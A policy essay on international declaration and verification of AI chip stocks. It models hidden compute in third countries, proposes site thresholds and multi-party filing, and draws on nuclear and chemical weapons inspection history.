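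Those comparisons defend registering chips better than they defend reading traffic. A pharmacy register records who bought a drug, while a tap on an AI data centre could reveal a company's plans or a citizen's private questions. Alexander admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and reject those that spread it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their draft, since governments could misuse central monitoring of chips and researchers. They argue that the present race is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Kokotajlo likewise argues that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives that allow AI development to continue. He adds that his plan would still work reasonably well if far more AI use had privacy guarantees.

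Both replies depend on the paper's assumptions about superintelligence. A country that doubts those assumptions has less reason to accept the surveillance, and a third country would also worry that two foreign governments might read its citizens' data. A regime that only counted chips would avoid most of this problem, because it would not require access to the content of anyone's work.

Monitoring would also be unequal. MIRI's draft gives special weight to independent checks by the United States and China. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one participant said that these two governments could probably run larger and better-informed covert projects than anyone else. Third countries would be inspected by the states that are probably most able to cheat, and would have fewer means of checking those states in return.

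### Can two governments bind the rest?

MIRI's researchers think a deal between only the United States and China would fail. Without enforcement elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up with the current frontier, probably within a couple of years. They also expect companies to move research abroad and scientists to leave for countries outside the agreement. MIRI's draft agreement would therefore forbid member countries' citizens and companies from assisting banned research anywhere.

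MIRI's proposal relies mainly on controlling the chip supply. If the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, a country outside it would find it nearly impossible to make the most advanced AI hardware. This is a strong argument about future chips, but it assumes that Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands cooperate, so an agreement between the United States and China alone would not be enough.

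Cutting off the supply of new chips puts the most pressure to join on host countries with large data centre plans and few chips. Most of the AI data centres planned in France would be useless without new chips. Malaysia already has a large stock, so it could stay out for a few years and still have substantial compute, although its foreign tenants might leave sooner.

Chips are smuggled into China despite existing export controls, which shows that trying to deny a country chips does not fully work. Smuggling into China might be lower under a joint agreement, because China would be enforcing the rules too. But hidden buyers inside China would still be a problem, and other countries would have a new incentive to smuggle chips.

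All of this assumes that the two leading powers reach a deal. Plan A gives itself only a 3–15% chance of happening, depending on the author, according to Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Plan A also estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply only a 2–8% chance that the two governments make such a deal and keep it in good order for a decade. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy requires.

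China may see little need for such a deal. According to the critical response to Plan A, the American lead in AI models is about eight months, and Beijing would probably not accept intrusive inspections to prevent a defeat it does not expect. Kokotajlo concedes that this would weaken China's motive for a deal, but says it would give the United States more reason to want one.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security company Gladstone AI and interviewed arms-control negotiators, think an emergency deal between the US and Chinese presidents, made after an AI incident that kills people, is more likely than a treaty. Jeremie Harris tells Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. A deal made that quickly would leave third countries little time to negotiate their own terms.

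The tools for verifying compliance with such an agreement may not be ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, writes that a treaty to pause AI training would today probably require data centres to shut down, with inspectors and satellites confirming that they had. Until monitoring equipment arrived, a host country such as Malaysia or Norway could have to close sites that serve ordinary customers.

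## Does hidden compute strengthen or weaken the case for including third countries?

Hidden compute mostly strengthens the case for including third countries in a declaration regime. If only the United States and China took part, the count would leave out every chip in other countries, which together probably amount to nearly twice as much compute as China has in total. The case is weaker where other records already cover those chips, or when a government mainly wants to know what one rival has.

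### A simple model of the unseen stock

A regime can fail to see a chip for two reasons. The chip may be in a state that the regime excludes, or it may be in a member state that leaves it out of its declaration:

unseen stock = chips in excluded states + (chips in member states × share missing from declarations)

Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as vendors had sold by the end of 2025, and third countries host 18% of them. An agreement covering only American and Chinese territory would miss 3.6 million even if both governments declared every chip there. If all countries joined and their declarations left out 1.5% of the chips, the share that Plan A expects to lose track of, the agreement would miss only 0.3 million.

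The table varies both inputs. Its figures, in millions of H100-equivalents, illustrate how the two parts combine and are not forecasts.

| Share missing from members' declarations | Third countries host 10%, left out | Third countries host 18%, left out | Third countries host 22%, left out | All countries included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 1.5% | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
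| 5% | 2.9 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

A perfect agreement between the United States and China would still miss third countries' 18% of the world's chips. A regime that included every country would have to miss the same share to do as badly. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling into China through 2025 is only 3.3% of the world's stock.

The model also shows what the benefit of inclusion depends on:

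reduction in unseen stock = third-country chips × (1 − share that third countries fail to declare)

This formula omits chips hidden in the United States or China because they stay hidden whether or not Malaysia joins. Chinese concealment is therefore no reason to exclude Malaysia. Chips hidden in third countries do reduce the benefit, but if those countries failed to declare a tenth of their chips, including them would still reveal 3.24 million.

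However, a two-country agreement would probably miss less than the full 3.6 million. Up to three of the 18 percentage points may be chips that smugglers have since taken to China, which would lower the figure to 3.0 million. The two governments could also make their companies declare the chips they own or rent abroad. American firms own perhaps a quarter to a half of third-country compute, and the Johor sites with probable Chinese tenants hold about another fifth. If those two groups do not overlap, declarations by American owners and Chinese tenants would cut the 3.6 million to between 1.1 and 2.0 million. That is still several times the 0.3 million that an agreement including every country might miss.

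### Where new chips would go

Exclusion could also make the excluded share grow, even if no existing data centre moved. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips sold in the next year will have more capacity than all the chips sold before, and companies can send them wherever they like. If excluded countries received 25% of the new chips instead of 18%, after one year they would have about 22% of the world's stock, or 11.6 million H100-equivalents out of 52 million. Without the shift they would have 9.4 million.

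MIRI worries about a similar problem with its proposed halt to superintelligence development. Member governments could secretly move research to unmonitored countries, and suspicion of this could destroy trust between members even if none of them did it.

Johor is good evidence that rules affect where companies use compute, since Chinese companies rent chips there largely because of American export controls. But having to declare chips is a much lighter burden than an export ban. Listing chip models and addresses costs almost nothing compared with the estimated $17.9 billion cost of DayOne's Nusajaya campus, so few companies would build in Brazil instead of Texas just to avoid declaring. The few owners who badly want secrecy might, and a regime has the most reason to count their chips. The incentive to move would be much stronger and more widespread under an agreement that also limited training.

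A limit on training also makes individual sites matter more. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, the estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents at Nusajaya could reach it in about 70 minutes, Firmus's data centre in Melbourne in about 15 hours, and Japan's public ABCI 3.0 machine in about five days. A real training run would be less efficient on the largest site, but not by enough to change the conclusion. Leaving out the Melbourne site would add only 0.2% of the world's compute to the unseen stock, yet a training run there could exceed the treaty's limit within a day.

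MIRI argues that a halt can work without every country, because outsiders would be cut off from new chips and their existing ones would wear out and become obsolete. That is plausible for a coalition that controls the chip factories, but a regime that only counts chips would not restrict sales, so the stock in excluded countries would keep growing. Even MIRI considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join.

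### Is the effort better spent on China?

The uncertainty about China's compute is much larger than most host countries' entire stock. ChinaTalk's 90% range for China spans 36 times Indonesia's documented compute, which Oracle could probably confirm if asked. The objection to including third countries is right for a small host with one well-known owner.

Hidden compute in China does not weaken the case for including third countries as a group. If China hosts 10% of the 20 million chips in the model, it has 2 million. Even if China declared none of them, less compute would go unreported than if third countries were excluded. If China's true stock were near the top of ChinaTalk's range, however, it would have about as much compute as all third countries together.

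However, governments worry more about chips in some countries than in others, and a simple count does not reflect this. Suppose China's declaration omitted 660,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. Those chips would matter more to an American official than the 3.6 million in third countries only if the official worried more than five times as much about an unseen chip in China as about one in an average third country. Many American officials probably do, since the third countries include Norway and Japan.

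By the ownership estimates above, American companies own 0.9 to 1.8 million of the 3.6 million H100-equivalents in third countries. A declaration limited to American territory would omit all of them, and that gap could be nearly as large as China's own stock. An agreement that counted all of China's chips but ignored American chips in Norway and Indonesia would look lopsided to Chinese officials, and China could reasonably refuse it.

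Another problem with the objection is that work on third countries need not take effort away from China, because the two jobs need different people. Finding hidden chips in China takes intelligence officers and satellite analysts, who aren't needed to get a declaration from Norway through a form, a visit and some follow-up questions. As MIRI points out, excluding countries also costs money, because members of an agreement would have to pay to monitor non-members, including those that turn out to pose no threat.

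### What exporters already know

An American official could object that Washington doesn't need declarations from its allies, because Nvidia knows what it sold them. This is a strong objection, since chips outside a declaration regime are not necessarily unknown. If officials could use American sales records to estimate the third-country stock to within 10%, the real uncertainty would be about 0.36 million H100-equivalents in either direction, and declarations would add much less than the model suggests. Harack also notes that satellite images and intelligence can reveal the broad shape of a country's investment in compute and power without its cooperation.

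These sources work best for a country such as Norway, which has a few large sites, American owners and little re-export trade, and worst for Malaysia, where chips are often re-exported after delivery. American sales records also leave out Huawei's chips, and Beijing can't see those records. Exporters' records are therefore a good substitute for declarations if the United States only wants the information for itself, but a poor one in an agreement with China.

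*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using export controls to keep AI compute in fewer countries, so that fewer governments would have to take part in verification. In the model, this would lower the 18%. But it would mean persuading countries such as France and India to give up data centres they have already announced, which seems far harder than asking them to count their chips.

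### More members, more delay

Scher and colleagues would keep the group that governs their agreement small, because an agreement can adapt faster when fewer parties have to approve each change. That is a good reason to limit how many countries vote, but a country can file a declaration without having a vote. Countries also wouldn't all have to join at once. In the forecast by Xie and colleagues, the eight largest hosts after the United States and China have about two-thirds of third-country capacity. If those eight joined, the 3.6 million unseen H100-equivalents would fall to about 1.2 million. The remainder would be spread across dozens of countries, few of which would have enough to justify a long negotiation just to complete a world total.

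Washington and Beijing should not wait even for the eight large hosts before holding a first exchange. They could learn a good deal about each other from an incomplete agreement and invite the hosts to join later.

The delay between joining a treaty and reporting under it can vary widely, as nuclear history shows. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons must give an inventory of their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects it. South Africa joined the treaty on 10 July 1991 and submitted its inventory 16 weeks later, on 30 October, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). North Korea joined in December 1985, but its inspection agreement did not enter into force until April 1992, more than six years later, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic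 Energy Agency* (1993). Each new member's willingness to comply therefore probably matters more than the number of members.

Leaks are a more serious worry, because every additional government that reads a declaration could leak it. But a third country could submit its own figures without seeing anyone else's, and it could withhold some details. South Africa refused to name the foreign suppliers of some of its uranium and withheld the shipping documents, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). The inspectors still completed their review, using plant records and samples. A host country could similarly declare its chips without naming the tenants, although this would make it harder for inspectors to compare its figures with other countries' figures.

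### South Africa's missing history

A false declaration might be worse than none if other governments believed it. But it might also help to expose a cheat, because it gives inspectors a specific claim to test. South Africa, North Korea and Syria each made a declaration that left out something important.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, then dismantled them before it accepted inspections. It finished melting down the highly enriched uranium and returning it to the country's atomic energy corporation ten days before it signed its inspection agreement. Olli Heinonen writes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that the first inventory did not mention the weapons programme. But the inventory did include the uranium. Demetrius Perricos, one of the inspectors, recalls in a transcript from the American laboratory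 PNNL that South Africa presented the ingots as part of its stock.

The inspectors had an unusually good chance to check South Africa's declared uranium inventory. The country had kept many records from the mid-1970s, although the rules required only five years' worth, and it let the inspectors visit every site they asked to see. They calculated how much uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, two enrichment plants should have produced, and compared that with the declared stock. The figures did not match. The inspectors thought poor bookkeeping might be the cause, because the plants had never carefully measured their depleted uranium, a by-product that managers considered nearly worthless. In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

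Six months later, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had once had nuclear weapons. The inspectors had even visited a military range in the Kalahari Desert and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had dug two shafts there in the 1970s for underground tests, then abandoned the site.

This was clearly false comfort, but it did little harm because the bombs no longer existed. The declaration was more useful after the announcement. Inspectors went back through thousands of operating records and greatly reduced the discrepancy at the plant that had made the bomb material. They concluded that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium matched what the plant could have produced. Without an inventory, they would have had no figure to compare with the plant's output.

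Similarly, a chip declaration could list every chip correctly without showing what the chips had trained. The gap in the uranium records also probably has a counterpart in the records of failed and retired chips, which have little value and which owners may not track carefully. If the chip totals don't match, investigators should expect innocent mistakes in those records, but a dishonest owner could use the same records as an excuse.

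### North Korea's mismatched samples

In its first inventory, submitted on 4 May 1992, North Korea declared a small quantity of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. By July, inspectors had found inconsistencies. Their samples of the plutonium and the nuclear waste did not appear to come from the same operation. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, compared them to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing the agency published (IAEA, 1993). There had to be more plutonium and waste somewhere, but inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

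Satellite images then showed two sites that looked like nuclear waste stores. Inspectors had already visited one and seen a one-storey building with military equipment inside, but images taken during its construction showed another floor below ground. North Korea refused further access, saying the sites were military. The IAEA requested a special inspection in February 1993, and North Korea announced in March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

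North Korea's declaration gave inspectors a specific claim to check, about one operation in one year, and the samples contradicted it. Blix told the Security Council that errors in such reports are common and that closer investigation usually clears them up, so the discrepancy alone would not have proved much. But North Korea then refused to explain it or open the sites, which breached a duty it had accepted. If it had stayed outside the inspection system, it would have had no obligation to explain the two suspicious sites in the satellite images.

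However, the declaration could neither force North Korea to open the sites nor reveal how much plutonium was missing. In May 1994, North Korean technicians removed about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor in a way that prevented later tests from establishing past production, according to NK News' *May 30, JUCHE 82 (1994)*.

A false chip declaration would in one respect be harder to detect than a false plutonium declaration. Plutonium carries physical evidence of how it was made, and Blix estimated that separating one kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. An H100 contains no trace of the other H100s in its shipment, so inspectors would have to rely on outside records such as import data or memory sales. Third countries hold many of those records, which is a further reason to include them even if their own data centres are small.

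### Syria's twenty amendments

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than a thousand people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation destroyed them, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

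But the declaration was incomplete. Bashar al-Assad's government amended it 20 times without meeting the OPCW's standards, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). Inspectors have listed 26 unresolved issues since 2014 and had settled seven by May 2026. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) adds that Syria declared 26 locations but that more than 100 others may have been involved.

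The breakthrough came when Assad fell in December 2024 and the new authorities let inspectors visit suspected sites, interview former weapons experts and copy documents. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria amended its declaration again in June, adding a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first chemical weapons destroyed in Syria since 2014, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*.

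Syria's chemical weapons provide evidence for both sides. Including Syria led to the destruction of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, probably the vast majority of its stock, and a two-part model like the one above would count that as a large success. But what remained was still dangerous. In 2020 the OPCW's governing council told Syria to declare the facilities behind three chemical attacks in March 2017, which took place more than three years after its original declaration. Syria did not do so within the 90 days it was given. A small hidden remainder can defeat much of the purpose of a ban on weapons or on large training runs.

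The Syrian case gives little reason to fear false comfort, though. The OPCW kept reporting that it could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete. With each amendment, Syria also admitted that the previous version had been wrong, and inspectors knew from the list of open issues what to look for when they finally gained access. The danger of false comfort seems to depend mainly on whether inspectors may say publicly that they are not satisfied. A regime that published national totals without saying which ones it had checked would be much more likely to mislead.

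All three cases involved governments that had built or sought weapons of mass destruction, so they are a poor guide to how Norway or Brazil would behave. Routine cases get less attention. According to the Belfer Center, the IAEA reported in its 2010 statement that it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities in 58 states that had accepted its fuller inspections. South Africa joined that list for the first time, 19 years after its first inventory.

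A chip regime would have to work faster than that. Even in North Korea's case, which moved more quickly, 11 months passed between its inventory and the finding that it was in breach. At the recent growth rate, the world's stock of AI compute would multiply by 2.4 in that time. Growth would make an old discrepancy less important for a world total, since chips that make up 5% of the stock today would make up less than 1% after two years. But growth would not help enforce a limit on training, because someone could use the missing chips to finish a prohibited run long before the dispute was settled.

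## Who should declare what, and above what size?

If a regime only counts compute, a sensible first rule would require host governments and chip owners each to list every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents. Every state would also report a national total that includes its smaller sites. A regime that bans large training runs would need a much lower threshold and would have to keep lowering it.

### Four possible thresholds

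Nobody knows how third countries' compute divides between large and small sites. The best-documented sites add up to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly all of it in Johor. If third countries had 15–18% of the world total in September 2026, they had at least 6 million, so roughly three-quarters of their compute was at less well-documented sites.

We can still make a rough estimate. Based on Epoch AI's site data, sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents hold about 40% of the world's AI compute. In third countries the share is probably at least 20%, because of Johor, and could be as high as 40%. Most AI chips belong to large cloud companies, which have little reason to run tiny sites, so we assume that 90% of compute is in sites above 1,000 H100-equivalents.

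Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, which they fitted to the data of Pilz and colleagues. In such a distribution, the share of compute above a given size falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in size. The share above 10,000 is then the geometric mean of the shares above 1,000 and 100,000:

√(0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 42%, or √(0.9 × 0.4) = 60%

If only 70% of compute were in sites above 1,000, the range would be 37–53% instead.

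| Threshold per site, in H100-equivalents | Third countries with a documented site above it | Rough share of third-country compute covered | Capacity of 20 sites just below it | Time for one site of this size to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Probably every country with serious AI research | Nearly all | 320 | 2 years |
| 1,000 | Malaysia, Indonesia, Norway, Australia, Japan | 90% (assumed) | 20,000 | 12 days |
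| 10,000 | Malaysia, Indonesia, Norway, Australia | 40–60% | 200,000 | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Malaysia, and the UAE once Stargate opens | 20–40% | 2 million | 3 hours |

The last column shows how quickly a site could reach the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Their figures assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. Britain, Germany, Japan and Singapore almost certainly have sites above 10,000 too, but much of their AI hardware is in general cloud data centres that no public list breaks down.

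A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents is too high for a useful count. Twenty undeclared sites just below it could together hold more compute than all of Johor. According to Pilz and colleagues, the known AI supercomputers in the European Union totaled only 50,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025, so this threshold would have missed all of them.

Lowering the threshold from 10,000 to 1,000 would add 30–50% of third-country compute but require many more declarations. If the added sites averaged 3,000 H100-equivalents, there would be 600 to 1,000 of them. Xie and colleagues identify only 391 AI-oriented facilities worldwide for 2030, averaging 124 MW each. Most of the added sites would therefore be unknown to researchers, and outsiders would struggle to notice if an owner left one out. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly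 easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

A very low limit, such as their own threshold of 16 H100s, involves a lot of work. They would register all sites above 10,000 on the first day of an agreement and those above 1,000 by the tenth, but allow two years for the smallest. They also count memory, so that nobody can build a large training cluster from slow chips with a lot of it. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes. Ten H200s exceed that, and so do five B300s, which are only as fast as about 12 H100s, so a university with one new server would have to file.

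The reporting threshold could start at 10,000 chips and drop to 1,000 after a year or two. Data centres with Chinese customers would find the second step easy, because the American rule of November 2026 already makes them watch a threshold of about 760 chips. Scher and colleagues warn that a staged start gives states more time to hide chips. That risk matters less if the regime only requires reporting and sets no limits, because most owners of a 5,000-chip cluster would gain little by hiding it.

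### Why a site threshold needs a national total

With a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents per site and no national total, about half of third-country compute would go unreported even if everyone obeyed the rules. A state could also build any amount of compute without reporting it, by using sites of 9,000. A national total would cover these smaller sites with little extra work, because the state can report them all on one line. To compile that figure, the state could require any company with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents in the country to report its total, however many buildings the chips are in.

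A national declaration should include every chip in the country, whoever owns it. Exemptions like those in the American diffusion framework of 2025 may make sense for an export limit, but they can make a national figure too low. The framework capped imports at about 50,000 H100s per country from 2025 to 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) points out that less advanced chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count towards the cap, and that a country could get around it by working with cloud companies that Washington had vetted. A country's total under the cap could therefore have been far below the compute located there.

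The total also helps with training that runs across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, working as one cluster of 100,000. Even if the split made training 30% more expensive, a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford it. Google has already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, although over its own fast network. Harack assumes that such training will lose little efficiency, and concludes that rules on AI development must cover small data centres as well as large ones.

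A site threshold of 10,000 would reveal none of those 20 data centres. The national total would show 100,000 H100-equivalents in small sites, but not whether the sites work together. Owners would have to report the network links between sites to show that. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or run a job together. They would also forbid states from splitting clusters to escape the threshold.

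Any threshold needs regular revision, up or down depending on its purpose. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents held 0.026% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the same site will hold 0.004% two years later, so a threshold used only for counting compute could rise without making the count less accurate. A threshold used to limit training has to fall, because training methods keep getting more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. However, whoever has the most compute will probably still have the best models, so an agreement concerned only with the most advanced AI at any time could concentrate on the largest holders.

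### One data centre, three declarations

Suppose a cloud company from country B owns 20,000 B300s, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. It bought them for a data centre in country A, and its main customer is a developer from country C. All three parties file declarations for the same date.

| Who files | What they count | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Host government (A) | Chips installed at the address | 19,200 |
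| Owner (B) | Chips it bought for the site and still owns | 20,000 |
| Tenant (C) | Chips it rents there | 16,000 |

The host's and owner's figures differ by 800 chips. When the regime's administrators ask why, the owner explains that 500 are spares in a warehouse in country D and 300 have failed and are at a repair depot in A. Country D must now add the 500 spares to its total. An inspector in the data centre would not have seen them. The 300 failed chips stay in A's total because, under the rules that Scher and colleagues propose, a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction.

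The tenant rents 3,200 fewer chips than the host counted. The owner says it rents 3,000 of these to a second customer and keeps 200 for its own use. All 20,000 chips now have a known location and owner, and those that are running have a known user.

To avoid double counting, the administrators add up only the host declarations. The other two sets sort the same chips in different ways:

chips by host = chips by owner = chips by user + chips not in use

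In this case, 20,000 = 20,000 = 19,200 + 800. If country A refused to take part, the administrators could use the owner's entry for that address until A joined, then replace it with A's own.

The method works because the three parties have different interests and records. If A left out the building, B's declaration would reveal it, and if both left it out, C's might. The check fails when one state is host, owner and tenant, as China and the United States each are for most of their own chips. Three-way filing would therefore work much better for a foreign-owned site in Johor than for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, where outsiders would still need satellite images and supply records.

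Tenants' declarations are the hardest to get right, because customers often rent by the hour. If one customer uses 2,000 chips by day and another uses the same chips by night, they would report 4,000 between them. Averaging over time solves this, since each would then report 1,000. Some tenants also sublet chips, and they would have to name their own large customers.

Still, of the three kinds of record, only tenant records would show who benefits from the hardware. Malaysia's host record alone would not, because a company can use chips from anywhere over the internet, as the policy researcher Lennart Heim stresses in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Nor would owners' records, since most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, as Epoch AI notes.

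If negotiators could get only two of the three declarations, they should choose the host's and the owner's. The host can send inspectors to the building, and the owner knows what it bought. Owners could confidentially list their largest customers, which would provide most of the information in tenant declarations without requiring thousands of tenants to file.

### What small holders should still report

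In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the Small Quantities Protocol, which set lighter duties for states with little nuclear material to declare. The first version made those duties too light. A state qualified if it had less than a set amount of nuclear material and none of it in a facility such as a reactor.

As Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022) explain in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*, the protocol suspended all inspections and most reporting duties, including the initial report of what material a state had. The agency therefore could not check that a state qualified, and granted the protocol unless it had information that cast doubt on the state's claim.

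On 20 September 2005 the agency's board declared the protocol a weakness in the inspection system and changed it. *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (IAEA, 2006) sets out the three changes. States with an existing or planned facility no longer qualify. States that still qualify must submit an initial report and allow inspectors to visit. They must also notify the agency as soon as they decide to build a facility. The burden on them remains small because they can combine their routine reports into one a year.

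Replacing the old text took much longer because each state had to agree to the change. Fifteen years after the decision, the agency's head was still writing to 31 countries that had kept the old text. At the end of 2024, 15 still had it, and the IAEA now declines to draw any conclusion about whether their material remains in peaceful use. Saudi Arabia had kept the old text even while planning a nuclear energy programme. It announced in September 2023 that it would give up the protocol, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024), and did so in 2024.

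The agency's Additional Protocol addressed a different problem, which was that states could declare some material and hide the rest. Inspectors had mainly checked what states declared. After the discovery of a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, the board approved a model text in 1997 (Mayhew, 2023). A state that accepts it gives inspectors more information and access to more places, so they can also look for undeclared material.

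The agency reports the two findings separately. In 2024, 137 states had both a full inspection agreement and an Additional Protocol. The agency concluded that *all* nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it concluded this only for *declared* material, because it was still checking for undeclared material. Its conclusion also covered only declared material for a further 31 states, which had no Additional Protocol.

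Much of this would suit chips. A state with fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents in total could file one page a year with its total, its largest site and a contact person, and accept that inspectors may visit. Even a state with no AI chips should file once and say so. The contact person matters, and a quarter of the states with a Small Quantities Protocol had not named one by the end of 2021. A chip regime should also publish separate findings on whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Its members should agree in advance that new thresholds apply to everyone on a fixed date, or some could keep an outdated exemption for 20 years.

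The timing of nuclear notice does not suit compute, because clusters can be built much faster than reactors. A reactor takes years to build, so notice at the time of the decision gives inspectors plenty of warning. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only 4,000 B300s, or 500 servers, and a company can install those in an existing building within months. DayOne's Nusajaya campus grew from 282,000 to an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. A country with little compute should therefore have to give notice when a company there orders enough chips to cross the threshold. Its government may also know less about the chips in the country than a nuclear regulator would know about nuclear material, because private firms import most AI chips and many countries have no register of them.

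### Error ranges, corrections and checks

A government that can only estimate its compute should be allowed to declare a margin of error. If Malaysia declared 1.3 million H100-equivalents with an error of 10% either way, the margin would be 130,000 in each direction, more than Indonesia's documented stock. Knowing the margin would help administrators decide where to send inspectors. But a dishonest state could claim a wide margin to hide chips.

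One remedy is to report two numbers, such as 1.1 million chips counted by serial number and 100,000 to 300,000 more estimated. The rules could require the estimated part to shrink each year and allow no estimates for sites with more than 10,000 chips. They should also standardize the chip specifications used for conversion. Otherwise many countries could make the same conversion error, and the errors would add up instead of cancelling out.

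Corrections should carry no penalty at first. Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to submit a register that lists the location, type, number, network links and, where available, serial numbers of their chips, and would require an update at least every 90 days. Those updates are a natural time to correct mistakes. Governments could also pay owners to come forward. Scher and colleagues suggest buying chips outright, offering owners cheap electricity if they move their chips to monitored sites, or buying broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret.

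The amnesty for a site should end as soon as anyone formally questions its entry. Otherwise, an owner could hide chips and "correct" the record without penalty just before an inspector arrived. After a challenge, an error could still be innocent, but the owner would have to explain it. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself, so that a state gains nothing by staying silent.

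Producers' records provide a check that does not depend on owners at all. A full chip balance would need detailed ledgers, which companies will be reluctant to share, but Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors could look at limited samples of sales data. If declarations include serial numbers, a small random sample would reveal a lot. The chance that a sample of n chips contains at least one undeclared chip is:

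1 − (1 − share undeclared)ⁿ

If 5% of chips were missing from declarations, a sample of 60 serial numbers would include at least one of them 95% of the time. If 1% were missing, the same chance would require a sample of about 300. Estimating a 5% gap to within one percentage point would take about 1,800, which is still very few compared with the many millions of AI chips in the world.

The sample has to come from a complete list, so it would not cover Huawei's chips unless China supplied a list of them. Some of the missing chips would be in transit or scrapped, and inspectors would have to trace each one. Taiwan's unusual status need not prevent this check. It is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

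When the records disagree and no explanation satisfies the other side, inspectors have to visit. Scher and colleagues want them to be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. In their draft, the Executive Council approves inspections at short notice. Its only members at first are the United States and China, and new decisions need both to agree. On that reading, either could block an inspection of its own sites, while a third country would have no vote on inspections of its own. Third countries would have good reason to demand the same right to request inspections that they grant to others.

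### Secrets and military sites

Most of the information in a declaration does not need to be public. A state could publish its national total and give site addresses and the names of owners and large customers only to the administrators. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1991 under START I, a treaty that reduced their nuclear arsenals. They exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement.

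Military chips are harder to deal with, because a government can call any data centre military if a regime exempts them entirely, and most governments with an army will refuse if it demands full access. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres on sensitive military sites, and Harack advises the same where possible. A compromise for the remaining chips would count them in the national total but let the state withhold their addresses, up to a limit.

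That limit should be a fixed number of chips, not a percentage. A 2% allowance would let the United States withhold the location of about 560,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as the Nusajaya campus was estimated to hold in October 2026. Norway could withhold the location of only about 1,000, based on its documented stock. A flat allowance of 10,000 would treat both countries alike and match the site threshold. Inspectors could still count the chips at a military site without seeing what they compute, if the host moved the chips to an agreed building for the visit or covered everything else.

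### What smaller states might get in return

A small state has little to gain from a world total, so the regime has to offer it something else. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia find that stricter nuclear reporting benefits the states that accept it in several ways. It makes ministries that rarely talk to each other coordinate, and the government learns what is happening on its own territory. It also gives neighbours less reason to suspect a secret programme, and gives the state a better claim to be heard when others write the rules.

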